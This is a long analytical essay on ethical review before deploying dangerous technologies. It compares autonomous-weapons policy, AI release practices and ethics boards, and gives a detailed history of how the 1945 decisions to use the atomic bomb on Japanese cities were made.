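# Ethical review before deploying weapons, dual-use technologies and frontier AI

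## What is reviewed when a dangerous technology is deployed

Ethical review before deployment is an organised examination of whether it is morally right to use a technology, and of what the people in charge could do instead, held while they can still decline to use it. Governments have made decisions about poison gas, the atomic bomb and research on dangerous pathogens, sometimes with such a review and sometimes without. AI companies face a similar choice when they finish a model that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. These cases differ considerably in what the reviewers could ask and whether their answer could change anything, and comparing them requires a few precise terms.

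### The decision

A deployment decision is the choice to use a technology or make it available to others. It is often confused with earlier decisions. For example, a laboratory may decide to research a nerve agent, a ministry to manufacture it, and an army to test it on an empty range, all before anyone decides to use it against people. Someone can consistently approve of all three decisions and still oppose using the agent, since a government may want a weapon only to deter an enemy who has the same one.

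The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Its 2023 text required senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needed both approvals again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment changed substantially. The second approval serves a purpose because nobody knows at the first one how well the weapon will perform or which war it will be used in. The policy did not cover work before formal development, which the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said included laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. Breaking Defense reported that even the most advanced autonomous weapons were still at that stage.

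Selling and publishing are harder to classify as deployment. A state that sells missiles makes a deployment decision, because it makes them available to others. The buyer still has to decide whether to fire them, and a review of the sale cannot settle that. Publishing a paper normally just ends a piece of research. But when the knowledge is itself dangerous, such as the steps for making a virus spread more easily, publication is the deployment, because the author cannot later refuse a reader who means harm.

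The decision can also set limits on how a technology is used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes protocols for deploying AI as determining whether, how and under what conditions a developer makes a system available. An army can likewise allow a weapon to be used against some targets but not others.

### Ethical, legal and safety review

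In a legal review of weapons, a state's lawyers assess whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to carry out this review. According to *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2006), the lawyers need to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use. The same weapon can pass review for one manner of use and fail for another.

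In a safety review, engineers or risk managers ask whether a system's risks, with its safeguards in place, are below a stated limit. In the usual process, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the organisation sets its criteria, estimates the risk and compares the two. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates again, until the risk is acceptable or it abandons the release. In American aviation, the regulator sets the limit by deciding how often catastrophic accidents may happen, whereas AI companies mostly set their own limits.

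Ethical reviewers ask whether the deployment is morally justified, given the alternatives. An invented case shows how much their answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions.

Suppose an army has a new guided shell. No treaty bans anything in it, and 998 of every 1,000 shells land within three metres of the aiming point, above the army's standard of 990. A commander wants to fire it at a barracks where sixty enemy conscripts are holding out. The army's lawyers have found the shell lawful, and they find the strike lawful too because the conscripts have not surrendered and no civilians live nearby. But the army has surrounded the barracks. The conscripts have no food or working radio and threaten nobody, and the commander's intelligence staff expect them to surrender within two days. An ethical reviewer should reject the strike because it would kill sixty people for something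 the army can get by waiting.

The other verdicts can also differ if the case is changed. If the propellant sometimes caught fire in the gun crew's hands, the shell would fail on safety but remain lawful. If the shell were filled with mustard gas, it would be unlawful however accurately it flew. The law can even forbid the milder option. It prohibits riot-control agents as a method of warfare, so a lawyer would have to rule out using tear gas at the barracks, even though an ethical reviewer might well prefer it to high explosive.

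The fault lies in this one strike and not in the weapon, which is why a single approval at the moment of adoption is not enough. Lawyers and engineers can clear a type of shell and review it again when someone modifies it or the law changes, but the moral question arises with each use. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes two general procedures for bringing a weapon to the battlefield in the United States, a legal review and a technical evaluation. The hypothetical shell could complete both without anyone having asked the moral question.

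### Formal and informal, advisory and binding

Much of the moral thinking about weapons has been informal: conversations between colleagues, a private memorandum, a letter to a minister. Nobody has to organise such deliberation or respond to it. A formal review has named members, a mandate, a procedure and a recorded result, but it isn't necessarily more serious, because a procedure can exist for years without being used. The Pentagon first adopted its senior review of autonomous weapons in 2012. In 2019, a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to an assessment of the revised policy by Human Rights Watch (2023). This could mean that no weapon had met the criteria for review, or that the department had set the criteria so that none would.

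The other distinction is whether a review can stop a deployment or only give advice that the decision-maker can overrule. The Interim Committee, which considered the use of the atomic bomb in 1945, was advisory, as are most of the ethics boards that AI companies have set up. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) found only one board whose decisions bound the company. This was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, not on whether to release a model.

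A board's power to bind a company is a matter of degree. A company can sign a contract that makes an outside board's decisions enforceable, but, as Schuett and colleagues point out, the board still cannot physically make the company comply, and the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach of contract. An advisory board has no veto, but it can publish its objections, or its members can resign. This pressure works only if the company minds the publicity. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

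### Five questions for comparing reviews

A committee of 1945 and an AI company's release procedure have little in common on paper. The same five questions apply to both:

1. What could the reviewers ask: whether to deploy at all, or only how, when and against whom?
2. Which alternatives did they examine?
3. Who sat on the review, and whom did its organisers leave out?
4. Could the reviewers stop the deployment?
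5. Did the review continue once the technology was in use?

The question reviewers are asked usually matters most. A minister who asks a committee to choose a target has already decided to use the weapon. Moral justification also involves considering alternatives, since the claim that a deployment is necessary means little until someone has looked at what else would achieve the same end.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive on developing and using AI across the British armed forces. A 2025 ministry report still names it as the principal policy framework. On the first question, its scope is mostly *how*. The directive says that compliance with the ministry's ethical principles depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some concept might be impossible to deliver ethically, but says it is much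 more likely that a team can modify the concept until it complies.

A team whose AI component carries a risk rated "major" or worse should record why it chose AI over existing technology. This is recommended rather than required, since the directive uses "should" for recommended practice and "must" for duties. The team compares only two ways of doing a military task and takes the task itself as given.

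The risk rating determines who decides. The most serious risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to central committees, and lesser ones stay with the branch that runs the project. Teams rate the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended, so a team that is too optimistic about its safeguards underrates the risk and also sends the decision to a more junior level. Teams must identify everyone the system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess the harm to them, but only officials and ministers give approval.

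Under the directive, those responsible must halt development or deployment if the ethical risks are unacceptable, until they can manage them. Elsewhere, it lets them trade ethical risk against operational effectiveness if they identify and manage the trade-off. Risk management must continue throughout the system's life. The ministry's cover note calls the document in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", with many of the supporting tools still in development. These rules do not establish how often anyone has halted a project under the directive.

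### Dual use and the forms of AI release

A dual-use technology is a technology or body of knowledge with both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. Defence ministries often use the term instead for a civilian product with a military application, such as a delivery robot that an army buys for its supply lines. The two senses overlap, but the first doesn't require military involvement. Schuett and colleagues give the example of AI systems for drug discovery, which someone could use to design biochemical weapons.

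A state reviewing a weapon under Article 36 need not analyse every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. For a dual-use technology, however, misuse is the main thing to examine, and the developer does not know the people who would commit it.

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are dual-use in this sense, and their developers can make them available in several ways. One is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. At this stage the model may already be writing the company's code. The developer can then give limited access to chosen testers or customers, run a public service where anyone can send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers, or publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make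 up the trained model, for anyone to download and run. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Companies' safety frameworks, their written policies on which capabilities require which safeguards, attach conditions to some of these steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "deployment" to mean making a system with its tools and interface available for real use, and "release" to mean giving others access to the underlying model, although everyday usage doesn't separate the two.

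### What war and competition do to a review

Human Rights Watch notes that named senior officials could waive the American review of autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need". Such urgency can be real, and soldiers may die because of a month's deliberation. But the officials who feel that urgency most are badly placed to judge whether the delay is acceptable.

An army has good reason to hide its methods from an enemy, but the same secrecy leaves fewer people at home able to object. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg investigation, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon had approved a revised targeting doctrine that April without disclosing it publicly. The new doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. The only version available to the public dates from 2018.

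Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that an AI product on the market generates user reports, press coverage and independent research, whereas regulators cannot reliably tell which models a company uses internally or what those models can do. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where the American regulator keeps inspectors on site.

Sunk costs affect reviews more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Weapons programmes can run for years before a review. Late reviewers are at a disadvantage even if they reason perfectly and recognise that money already spent is no reason to deploy. The finished system is cheap to use, while any alternative that nobody developed is expensive and years off. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022)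 raises a related problem with Article 36 reviews, which typically come late in acquisition, when designers can no longer easily rework the system in response.

Fear of a rival is another source of pressure. The revised American doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI and the speed of future warfare as reasons completely autonomous systems may be necessary. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, which Schuett and colleagues cite as an example of commercial pressure on safety. Stix and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as companies automate AI research, because the leading company could use its lead to get further ahead.

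Unlike haste, secrecy and sunk costs, fear of a rival may also be a good reason to deploy. If an enemy is about to field a weapon, and fielding it first would prevent something worse, an ethical reviewer has to take that into account. So reviewers should ask for evidence that the rival has the technology, that it would deploy it, and that deploying first would help. Nobody has to produce that evidence when the fear merely shortens the schedule or keeps the question of whether to deploy off the agenda.

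## Whether to use a weapon, or only how: the atomic bomb in 1945

On 6 and 9 August 1945, American bombers attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) puts the death toll at 140,000 in Hiroshima within five months, and at about 60 percent of that in Nagasaki. Two committees and a panel of physicists had advised on the attacks since the spring. They compared cities, considered a warning and discussed a harmless demonstration, but nobody had asked any of them to examine whether the United States should use the bomb on people.

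### Who could discuss policy

In the autumn of 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, took President Roosevelt a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. According to Ord, Bush explained that scientists in Britain also advised on how to use the weapon, which American scientists did not yet do. Roosevelt chose not to give American scientists that role. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy, partly to silence two of them, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. A Top Policy Group handled broad policy. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, lists its members as Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall.

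Ord calls excluding the scientists from official discussion of the bomb's use a large mistake, because they did much of the best thinking about its consequences, while the politicians spent very little time on it. He thinks officials should have commissioned written advice from the scientists, while remaining free to ignore it. Roosevelt's position had some merit, since physicists have no mandate to settle war aims. But Stimson and Marshall were also running a world war, and for three and a half years the people who knew most about the bomb could investigate whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere but had no official place to discuss the bomb's use, including whether to drop it on a city.

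Harry Truman received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death. The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). In that time Truman had to absorb a 23-page report by General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, and a three-page memorandum by Stimson. Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" (quoted in National Security Archive 2005). Stimson wrote of "a certain moral responsibility", with in mind the disaster that could follow if the weapon spread without control after the war, and he proposed national and international regulation. The moral argument Truman heard at this briefing therefore concerned the postwar world, not the coming attack.

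### Choosing a city

Groves had by then created a committee of officers and scientists to recommend targets. The Target Committee (1945) met in Robert Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May. Many of the scientists had feared a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered two days before the meeting. The agenda had eleven items, from the height of detonation to rehearsals, and none concerned whether to attack.

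The physicist Joyce Stearns had looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that a blast could damage effectively and that were unlikely to be attacked before August. Groves later said the last condition was meant to allow accurate measurement of the bomb's effects, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014). The members put Kyoto first and Hiroshima second. Kyoto had a million inhabitants, and as an intellectual centre it had people "more apt to appreciate the significance" of the weapon. Hiroshima had an army depot and a port, and the nearby hills would probably focus the blast and increase the damage.

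The members also agreed that any small, strictly military target should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage. Bombs were scarce and aiming was uncertain, so a bomb that missed an isolated target might be wasted. In this way a city became the target without anyone arguing that it was right to kill its inhabitants. Malloy's *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* traces the assumption that cities would be the primary target to Los Alamos in 1943–44, and to similar technical concerns about delivery. Officials in Washington had at first talked about a military target.

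The committee was meticulous about the safety of Americans. Its members worked out what a crew should do if it had to land with the bomb on board, and worried that water leaking into the uranium bomb would start a nuclear reaction near American installations. Oppenheimer recommended that no aircraft come within two and a half miles of the explosion. The members liked the idea of following the bomb with an incendiary raid, since the bomb would probably paralyse the city's firefighters, but they put the raid off until the next day, partly to protect the aircrews from radioactive clouds and partly to get clear photographs of the damage from the bomb alone. One member, William Penney, had the task of calculating how far from the explosion people would die, yet the summary of the meeting contains no estimate of how many would die.

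The committee recognised that bombing the Emperor's palace was a political question beyond its remit. It declined to recommend the bombing and left the decision to the "authorities on military policy", but it treated the choice of Kyoto as a target as its own to make.

### The Interim Committee

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May, with Truman's approval, and chaired it. The other members were his assistant George Harrison, Ralph Bard of the Navy, William Clayton of the State Department, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman. The official mandate covered wartime controls, later publicity, postwar research and the laws needed for these. *The Interim Committee Report*, from the same online history of the project, describes the job more broadly as recommending the proper use of atomic weapons in wartime, but even this wording implies that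 they would be used.

The Nuclear Museum lists six options then in circulation: tactical support for an invasion, a demonstration before observers, a demonstration on a military target, an attack on a military target, and an attack on a city with or without warning. None involved holding the bomb back. Arthur Compton, Karl's brother and an adviser to the committee, remembered the bomb's use as "a foregone conclusion" from the start. Groves wrote that the committee was meant less to give advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves was a self-serving witness, and Wellerstein warns against trusting his later recollections, but this account is consistent with the committee's mandate, which included publicity and left out the attack.

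Over lunch on 31 May, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The others raised four objections: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area, they might shoot down the plane, and the weapon would lose its shock value. The risks to prisoners and the plane applied only to a demonstration over Japan at an announced time and place. A test before foreign observers on an empty island would have avoided both. The risk of a dud was real, but a dud over Hiroshima would also have been embarrassing, and would have left Japan with the uranium. The loss of shock was the most serious objection, but the group could not establish in an hour's conversation how much shock a surrender required.

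Summing up that afternoon, Stimson concluded that the United States could give no warning and could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should try to make a profound psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested, and Stimson agreed, that the best target would be a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses. According to the National Security Archive, the historian Barton Bernstein reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the target was neither wholly military nor wholly civilian. The description let everyone present think of the target as a factory, although the blast would reach far beyond it.

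On 29 May Marshall, the Army's most senior officer, told Stimson and an assistant secretary, John McCloy, that ill-considered use of the bomb could bring condemnation on the country. He suggested striking a purely military target first, such as a large naval installation, and then, if necessary, naming several manufacturing centres and telling the people there to leave. On 1 June the civilian committee advised a harsher plan, which was to use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant with workers' homes around it. It called the final choice of target "essentially a military decision".

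Stimson took this to Truman on 6 June. He also told the president that he disliked the bombing of whole cities because it harmed America's reputation, and that he feared the Air Force would leave no suitable target for the new bomb.

### The panel's answer on a demonstration

The committee then asked its Scientific Panel, the physicists Arthur Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, about the first use of the bomb. They replied on 16 June in the one-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel reported that some of their fellow scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration and others wanted the military use most likely to bring surrender. It sided with the second group, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

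The word "likely" sets a demanding standard. A demonstration can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, because the attacker can still attack afterwards. On Ord's figures, the two bombings killed roughly 224,000 people within months, so a demonstration with one chance in ten of ending the war would have spared some 22,000 lives on average. A reviewer would have to weigh this against the deaths during the delay, the loss of one of very few bombs, and the possibility that a failed demonstration would stiffen Japanese resistance. These might have outweighed the lives spared. The panel gave no probability and made no such comparison.

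The panel was also in a poor position to make one. Its four members wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they had known nothing about the military situation in Japan, including whether an invasion was unavoidable. They were candid about their limits, but the committee had asked physicists a question that depended mostly on what the Japanese cabinet was thinking, and then relied on their answer. The committee concurred with the panel on 21 June and confirmed its own advice, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

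The panel's one recommendation that would have changed events before the attack was that the government tell Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand and invite suggestions for cooperation. The Interim Committee reduced this to a mention at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. At Potsdam, Truman only hinted to Stalin that the bomb existed.

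### Kyoto, the strike order and the halt

Stimson overruled the Target Committee and refused to have Kyoto bombed, citing its status as the former capital and a centre of Japanese culture. Groves repeatedly argued for bombing the city. In an interview in the early 1960s, he still called Stimson's conduct "interference", although he also thought that Kyoto should put up a statue to Stimson.

Stimson last raised Kyoto with Truman on 24 July. According to his diary entry that night, he argued that bombing the city would be a "wanton act" that could leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against Russia after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically. Removing Kyoto from the target list spared its inhabitants but did not reduce the number of attacks, because Nagasaki replaced it. Stimson's case for sparing Kyoto rested on culture and postwar alliances, not on a general objection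 to killing civilians, which would have applied to Hiroshima as well.

The next day General Thomas Handy, acting for Marshall in Washington, sent the Air Force a strike order that Groves had drafted. The commander was to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki once the weather allowed after about 3 August, and further bombs as soon as they were ready. The attack on Nagasaki therefore needed no new decision, and officers in the Pacific brought it forward by two days because of the weather forecast. Truman issued no written order, and Groves later said that people who looked for one misunderstood how the project worked.

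On the day of the order, Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to make soldiers and sailors the target "and not women and children". He added that the target would be "a purely military one", but neither description fit the order that had just gone out.

On 10 August Groves told Marshall that the next plutonium bomb would be ready ahead of schedule, for use within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop. Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce, recorded that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". Under the order of 25 July, the bombing would have continued unless someone intervened. Now, with two cities already in ruins, somebody had to justify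 the next attack for the first time in the process, because it could not go ahead without the president's approval.

### The objectors inside the project

The most developed objection came from the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, where most of the urgent work was finished. In a report submitted on 11 June, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck argued that the United States could not keep the secret for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and lose the United States the trust needed for international control. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, they could accept military use, provided that the allies and the American public approved.

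Most of this reasoning concerned postwar strategy, and little of it concerned the victims. One of the seven signatories was Stearns, who a month earlier had drawn up the list of candidate cities for the Target Committee. In Franck's group he could ask whether to destroy a city at all. His work for both groups is direct evidence that a reviewer's answer depends on the question, though not proof, since he could also have changed his mind in between. Arthur Compton forwarded the report with a note complaining that it overlooked the lives the bomb might save.

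Bard, the Navy's member of the Interim Committee, had second thoughts after supporting its recommendation. In a memorandum of 27 June he asked for a warning two or three days before the attack, which he thought suited America's standing as a humanitarian nation and its people's sense of fair play. He also suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives, tell them about the bomb and Russia's position, and offer assurances about the Emperor. He made the proposal because he believed that Japan might be looking for a way to surrender, but it did not change the plan.

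On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, polled 150 of its scientists on five options:

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 |
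| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 |

The poll's result depends on how one reads its second option, a "military demonstration in Japan". Compton told the Army that this was the strongly favoured procedure and his own preference. The phrase could mean bombing an isolated base, but an official could also take it to mean bombing Hiroshima and then pausing. If the option's 69 votes count as support for an attack, 61 percent of the scientists backed one. If they count as support for a warning shot, 83 percent wanted some demonstration before full use or instead of it. Only 19 of the 150 opposed any military use in the war. Daniels did at least include non-use as an option, which the official committees never put to a vote.

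Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had tried to keep fission research out of print in 1939, went further than the poll. Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, at first asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the laboratory signed. In a cover letter of 4 July 1945 to colleagues at other sites, Szilard noted that people widely condemned Germans for staying silent about Nazi crimes, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence. The same day Groves (1945), who was looking for grounds to act against Szilard, asked Winston Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with him in a letter published as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

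Szilard softened the text to win more signatures. He and 69 colleagues signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had still refused, and even then to weigh the danger of an arms race.

Truman never saw the petition, and accounts differ over who stopped it. Ord writes that it went through Byrnes, the "soon-to-be secretary of state", who opposed it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when an assistant of Stimson's filed it as secret. The second account is more likely to be right. Byrnes had already become secretary of state on 3 July and was at Potsdam when Szilard finished the petition. Szilard did try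 to persuade Byrnes in person, but that was in late May, and Ord seems to have merged the two episodes. The petition also survives among the papers of Stimson's assistants, which fits the museum's account. On this account, Groves stopped the petition by delaying it for two weeks, without having to reject it.

### The five questions applied to 1945

The reviewers could ask how, when and against what to use the bomb. The Scientific Panel came closest of any official body to asking whether to use it, in its page on a demonstration, but the alternative it considered was still a display of the weapon.

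They examined few alternatives. Lawrence's suggestion was discussed during part of a lunch and answered in a page. The Interim Committee did not compare the attack with changing the surrender terms, waiting for Russia to enter the war, or continuing the blockade, although officials elsewhere in Washington were discussing all three. The committee started from the assumption that the bomb would be used, so it had no particular reason to consider them.

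Its members were mostly civilians, and several had spent years building the bomb. Stimson left out Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, who had been ambassador in Tokyo for a decade and knew more about Japanese politics than anyone on the committee. The Chicago objectors had no seat either and relied on Arthur Compton to take their views to a panel that disagreed with them. Secrecy kept Congress and the public out, and nobody had the task of representing the people who would be bombed.

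Both committees and the panel could only give advice, so none of them could stop the attack, and Bard's change of mind had no formal effect. Stimson could strike a city off the list because he was the secretary of war, not because he also chaired a review.

The Interim Committee continued to exist after Hiroshima, but its remaining work was publicity, legislation and postwar control. No one had arranged to examine the results of the first attack before the second, three days later. Truman's halt after the second attack served as a review during use, but he ordered it on his own initiative, in response to reports of mass death.

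### Was there a decision?

Most later defences of the bombing rest on the article Stimson published in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947 in answer to growing criticism. He wrote that an invasion might have caused over a million casualties among American forces alone, and that the bomb was the least abhorrent choice. He presented the Interim Committee as a group of responsible people who had carefully considered the alternatives and rejected them. He also recalled that from 1941 to 1945 he had never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest that the government should not use atomic energy in the war. He meant this as evidence of consensus, but it is also strong evidence that nobody in authority had examined whether to use the bomb.

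In Bernstein's view, Truman "never questioned" the assumption, inherited from Roosevelt, that the United States would and should use the bomb. Officials did not look for a way to avoid using it because they saw no reason to. Another historian, Robert Norris, describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans".

Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue instead that Truman made "a real decision" among various forms of diplomacy and warfare. Alperovitz holds that the leaders knew of other ways to end the war and rejected them largely because the bomb would strengthen their position against the Soviet Union. He can cite Stimson's diary for May, where Stimson calls the bomb a "royal straight flush" and the "master card" of diplomacy, and Truman's remark to the diplomat Joseph Davies that he wanted to delay talks with Stalin until after the first atomic test. The National Security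 Archive notes that other historians deny any link between the timing of the Potsdam conference and a wish to intimidate the Soviets. Even if the link is real, it shows only that officials expected a diplomatic benefit. Alperovitz must show that they would have chosen differently without it, and the diary entries don't establish that, because a government that already intended to use the bomb would also have welcomed the leverage.

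In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein also questions what Truman thought he was approving. He takes the journal entry of 25 July at face value and argues that Truman believed he had chosen a military target over a civilian one by sparing Kyoto, and learned otherwise only after Hiroshima. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Wellerstein points out that Stimson's notes of the briefings never show him telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a draft announcement named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb* describes Truman as "deciding without actually choosing".

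Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars disagree with him. Stimson's notes are weak evidence, because he might not have written down what he and Truman took for granted, and the two had discussed the bombing of Japanese cities on 6 June. Truman may also have written in his diary what he wished were true. Still, the theory explains the halt of 10 August better than its rivals. If Truman had knowingly approved the destruction of several cities one after another, it would be odd for the deaths of children to stop him after the second.

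These positions conflict less than they seem to. Officials made real choices about Kyoto, the warning and the target, but nobody with authority raised not using the bomb as an option. The evidence for Bernstein's view is strongest, since it includes testimony from Stimson, Groves and Arthur Compton, none of whom wanted to discredit the bombing. If he is right, Stimson's appeal to the Interim Committee fails as a defence, because a committee's agreement on how to use a weapon does not show that using it was right, even if that conclusion is correct.

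### Killing the innocent and saving lives

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made the best-known moral case against the bombing in 1956, when the University of Oxford proposed to give Truman an honorary degree. In the pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree*, she argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. By the innocent she meant people who are neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means to fight. She was not a pacifist, and she accepted that soldiers may attack a military target knowing that some civilians will die, if those deaths are unintended and not disproportionate.

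Truman's defenders had told the university that he could hardly be blamed for a decision in which so many people had taken part. Anscombe ridiculed the idea that signing an order carried no responsibility. Bernstein's history makes her point harder to apply, since nobody has found quite the order she had in mind. But it hardly excuses Truman, because a commander who can stop an attack and doesn't has still let it happen.

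The committees' own criteria suggest that the killing at Hiroshima was a means, not a side effect of striking a war plant and an army depot. Planners would gladly do without a side effect, but the Target Committee wanted a large urban area and the greatest psychological effect, and Stimson wanted to make an impression on as many inhabitants as possible. A defender could reply that the shock came from the ruined city, so an empty Hiroshima would have served equally well. In that case, the planners should have welcomed any safe way to get people out. Marshall had suggested telling civilians to leave, but the Interim Committee advised against any warning.

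People who defend the bombing by the lives it saved can accept all of this. They judge each option by how many people it would kill, and they hold that an invasion would have killed more than the bombs did, including more Japanese civilians. The Scientific Panel described saving American lives as an "obligation to our nation". Defenders can add that the alternatives also killed innocent people, since a blockade starves children before soldiers. Ord puts the death toll of the Tokyo fire raid of March 1945 at 100,000, in a conventional bombing campaign that killed 400,000 Japanese civilians and would have continued without a surrender. Anscombe's principle condemns the fire raids too, so for her the comparison doesn't justify the atomic bomb. But it does help explain why so few officials in 1945 thought the bomb needed its own moral inquiry.

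The number of lives saved by avoiding an invasion is uncertain. Bernstein found that military planners in June 1945 had estimated no more than about 46,000 American deaths in an invasion, far below the figures that became common after the war. General George Lincoln of the Army's planning staff derided former president Herbert Hoover's estimate of 500,000 casualties. But the planners could have been wrong, and Japan was reinforcing the landing area that summer. Even if their lower figures were right, an invasion could easily have killed more people than the two bombs once Japanese deaths are included.

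Anscombe conceded that, given the conditions, the bombs probably saved a great many lives. But she rejected those conditions, namely the demand for unconditional surrender and the disregard of signs that Japan wanted to negotiate. So although she and the defenders of the bombing disagree about whether saving more lives could ever justify the bombing, both sides need to know whether invasion was really the alternative.

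### Was invasion the only alternative?

The Allies planned their first landing in Japan for 1 November, 87 days after Hiroshima, so in early August they did not have to choose between the bomb and an invasion. They could have tried something else and kept both in reserve. The war was killing civilians and prisoners across Asia every week, which was a reason not to delay, but the harm from delay should be measured by the deaths in those extra weeks of fighting rather than by the casualties expected from an invasion.

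One possibility was to wait for the Soviet Union to enter the war. It declared war on 8 August and attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria on the 9th, the day of the Nagasaki bomb, so historians cannot easily separate the effects of the attack from those of the bombs. In June Lincoln had guessed that Soviet entry would convince Japan that its position was hopeless only if combined with a landing or the imminent threat of one. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946, too late to inform Truman's decision, that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability before November, even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Bernstein and others have found that the survey's interviews with Japanese leaders do not support such a firm claim.

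Changing the surrender terms is the alternative with the best contemporary evidence. Ord argues that the demand for unconditional surrender made an invasion necessary, and that the phrase entered Allied policy through a slip of Roosevelt's tongue in 1943. The slip is doubtful, since Roosevelt had discussed the phrase beforehand and had it in his notes, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. The Japanese government most wanted to keep the Emperor, and the Allies eventually let him stay.

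Softer terms might still have failed. An excerpt from *Hiroshima Nagasaki* in The New Rambler Review argues that Tokyo would have seen leniency as weakness, and cites polls in which a large majority of Americans favoured unconditional surrender and a third wanted the Emperor hanged. The Japanese government's deliberations support the first point. Even on 9 August, after Hiroshima and the Soviet attack, the six members of the Supreme War Council split evenly over whether to seek any conditions beyond keeping the Emperor's position, and the Emperor himself had to decide.

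But an offer, like a demonstration, could be worth making without being certain to succeed. On 26 June Stimson, Grew and the secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal, discussed a proposed warning to Japan. According to minutes published by the U.S. State Department, they thought it might bring about a surrender and that trying would do no harm. Stimson's draft allowed for a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty. Truman and Byrnes issued the final text, the Potsdam Declaration, without that assurance or any mention of the bomb. On 21 June the Interim Committee had confirmed its advice to attack without warning. Stimson took part in both groups' deliberations, but neither group had the job of comparing a better offer with an attack on a city.

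## How much risk of catastrophe a decision-maker may accept

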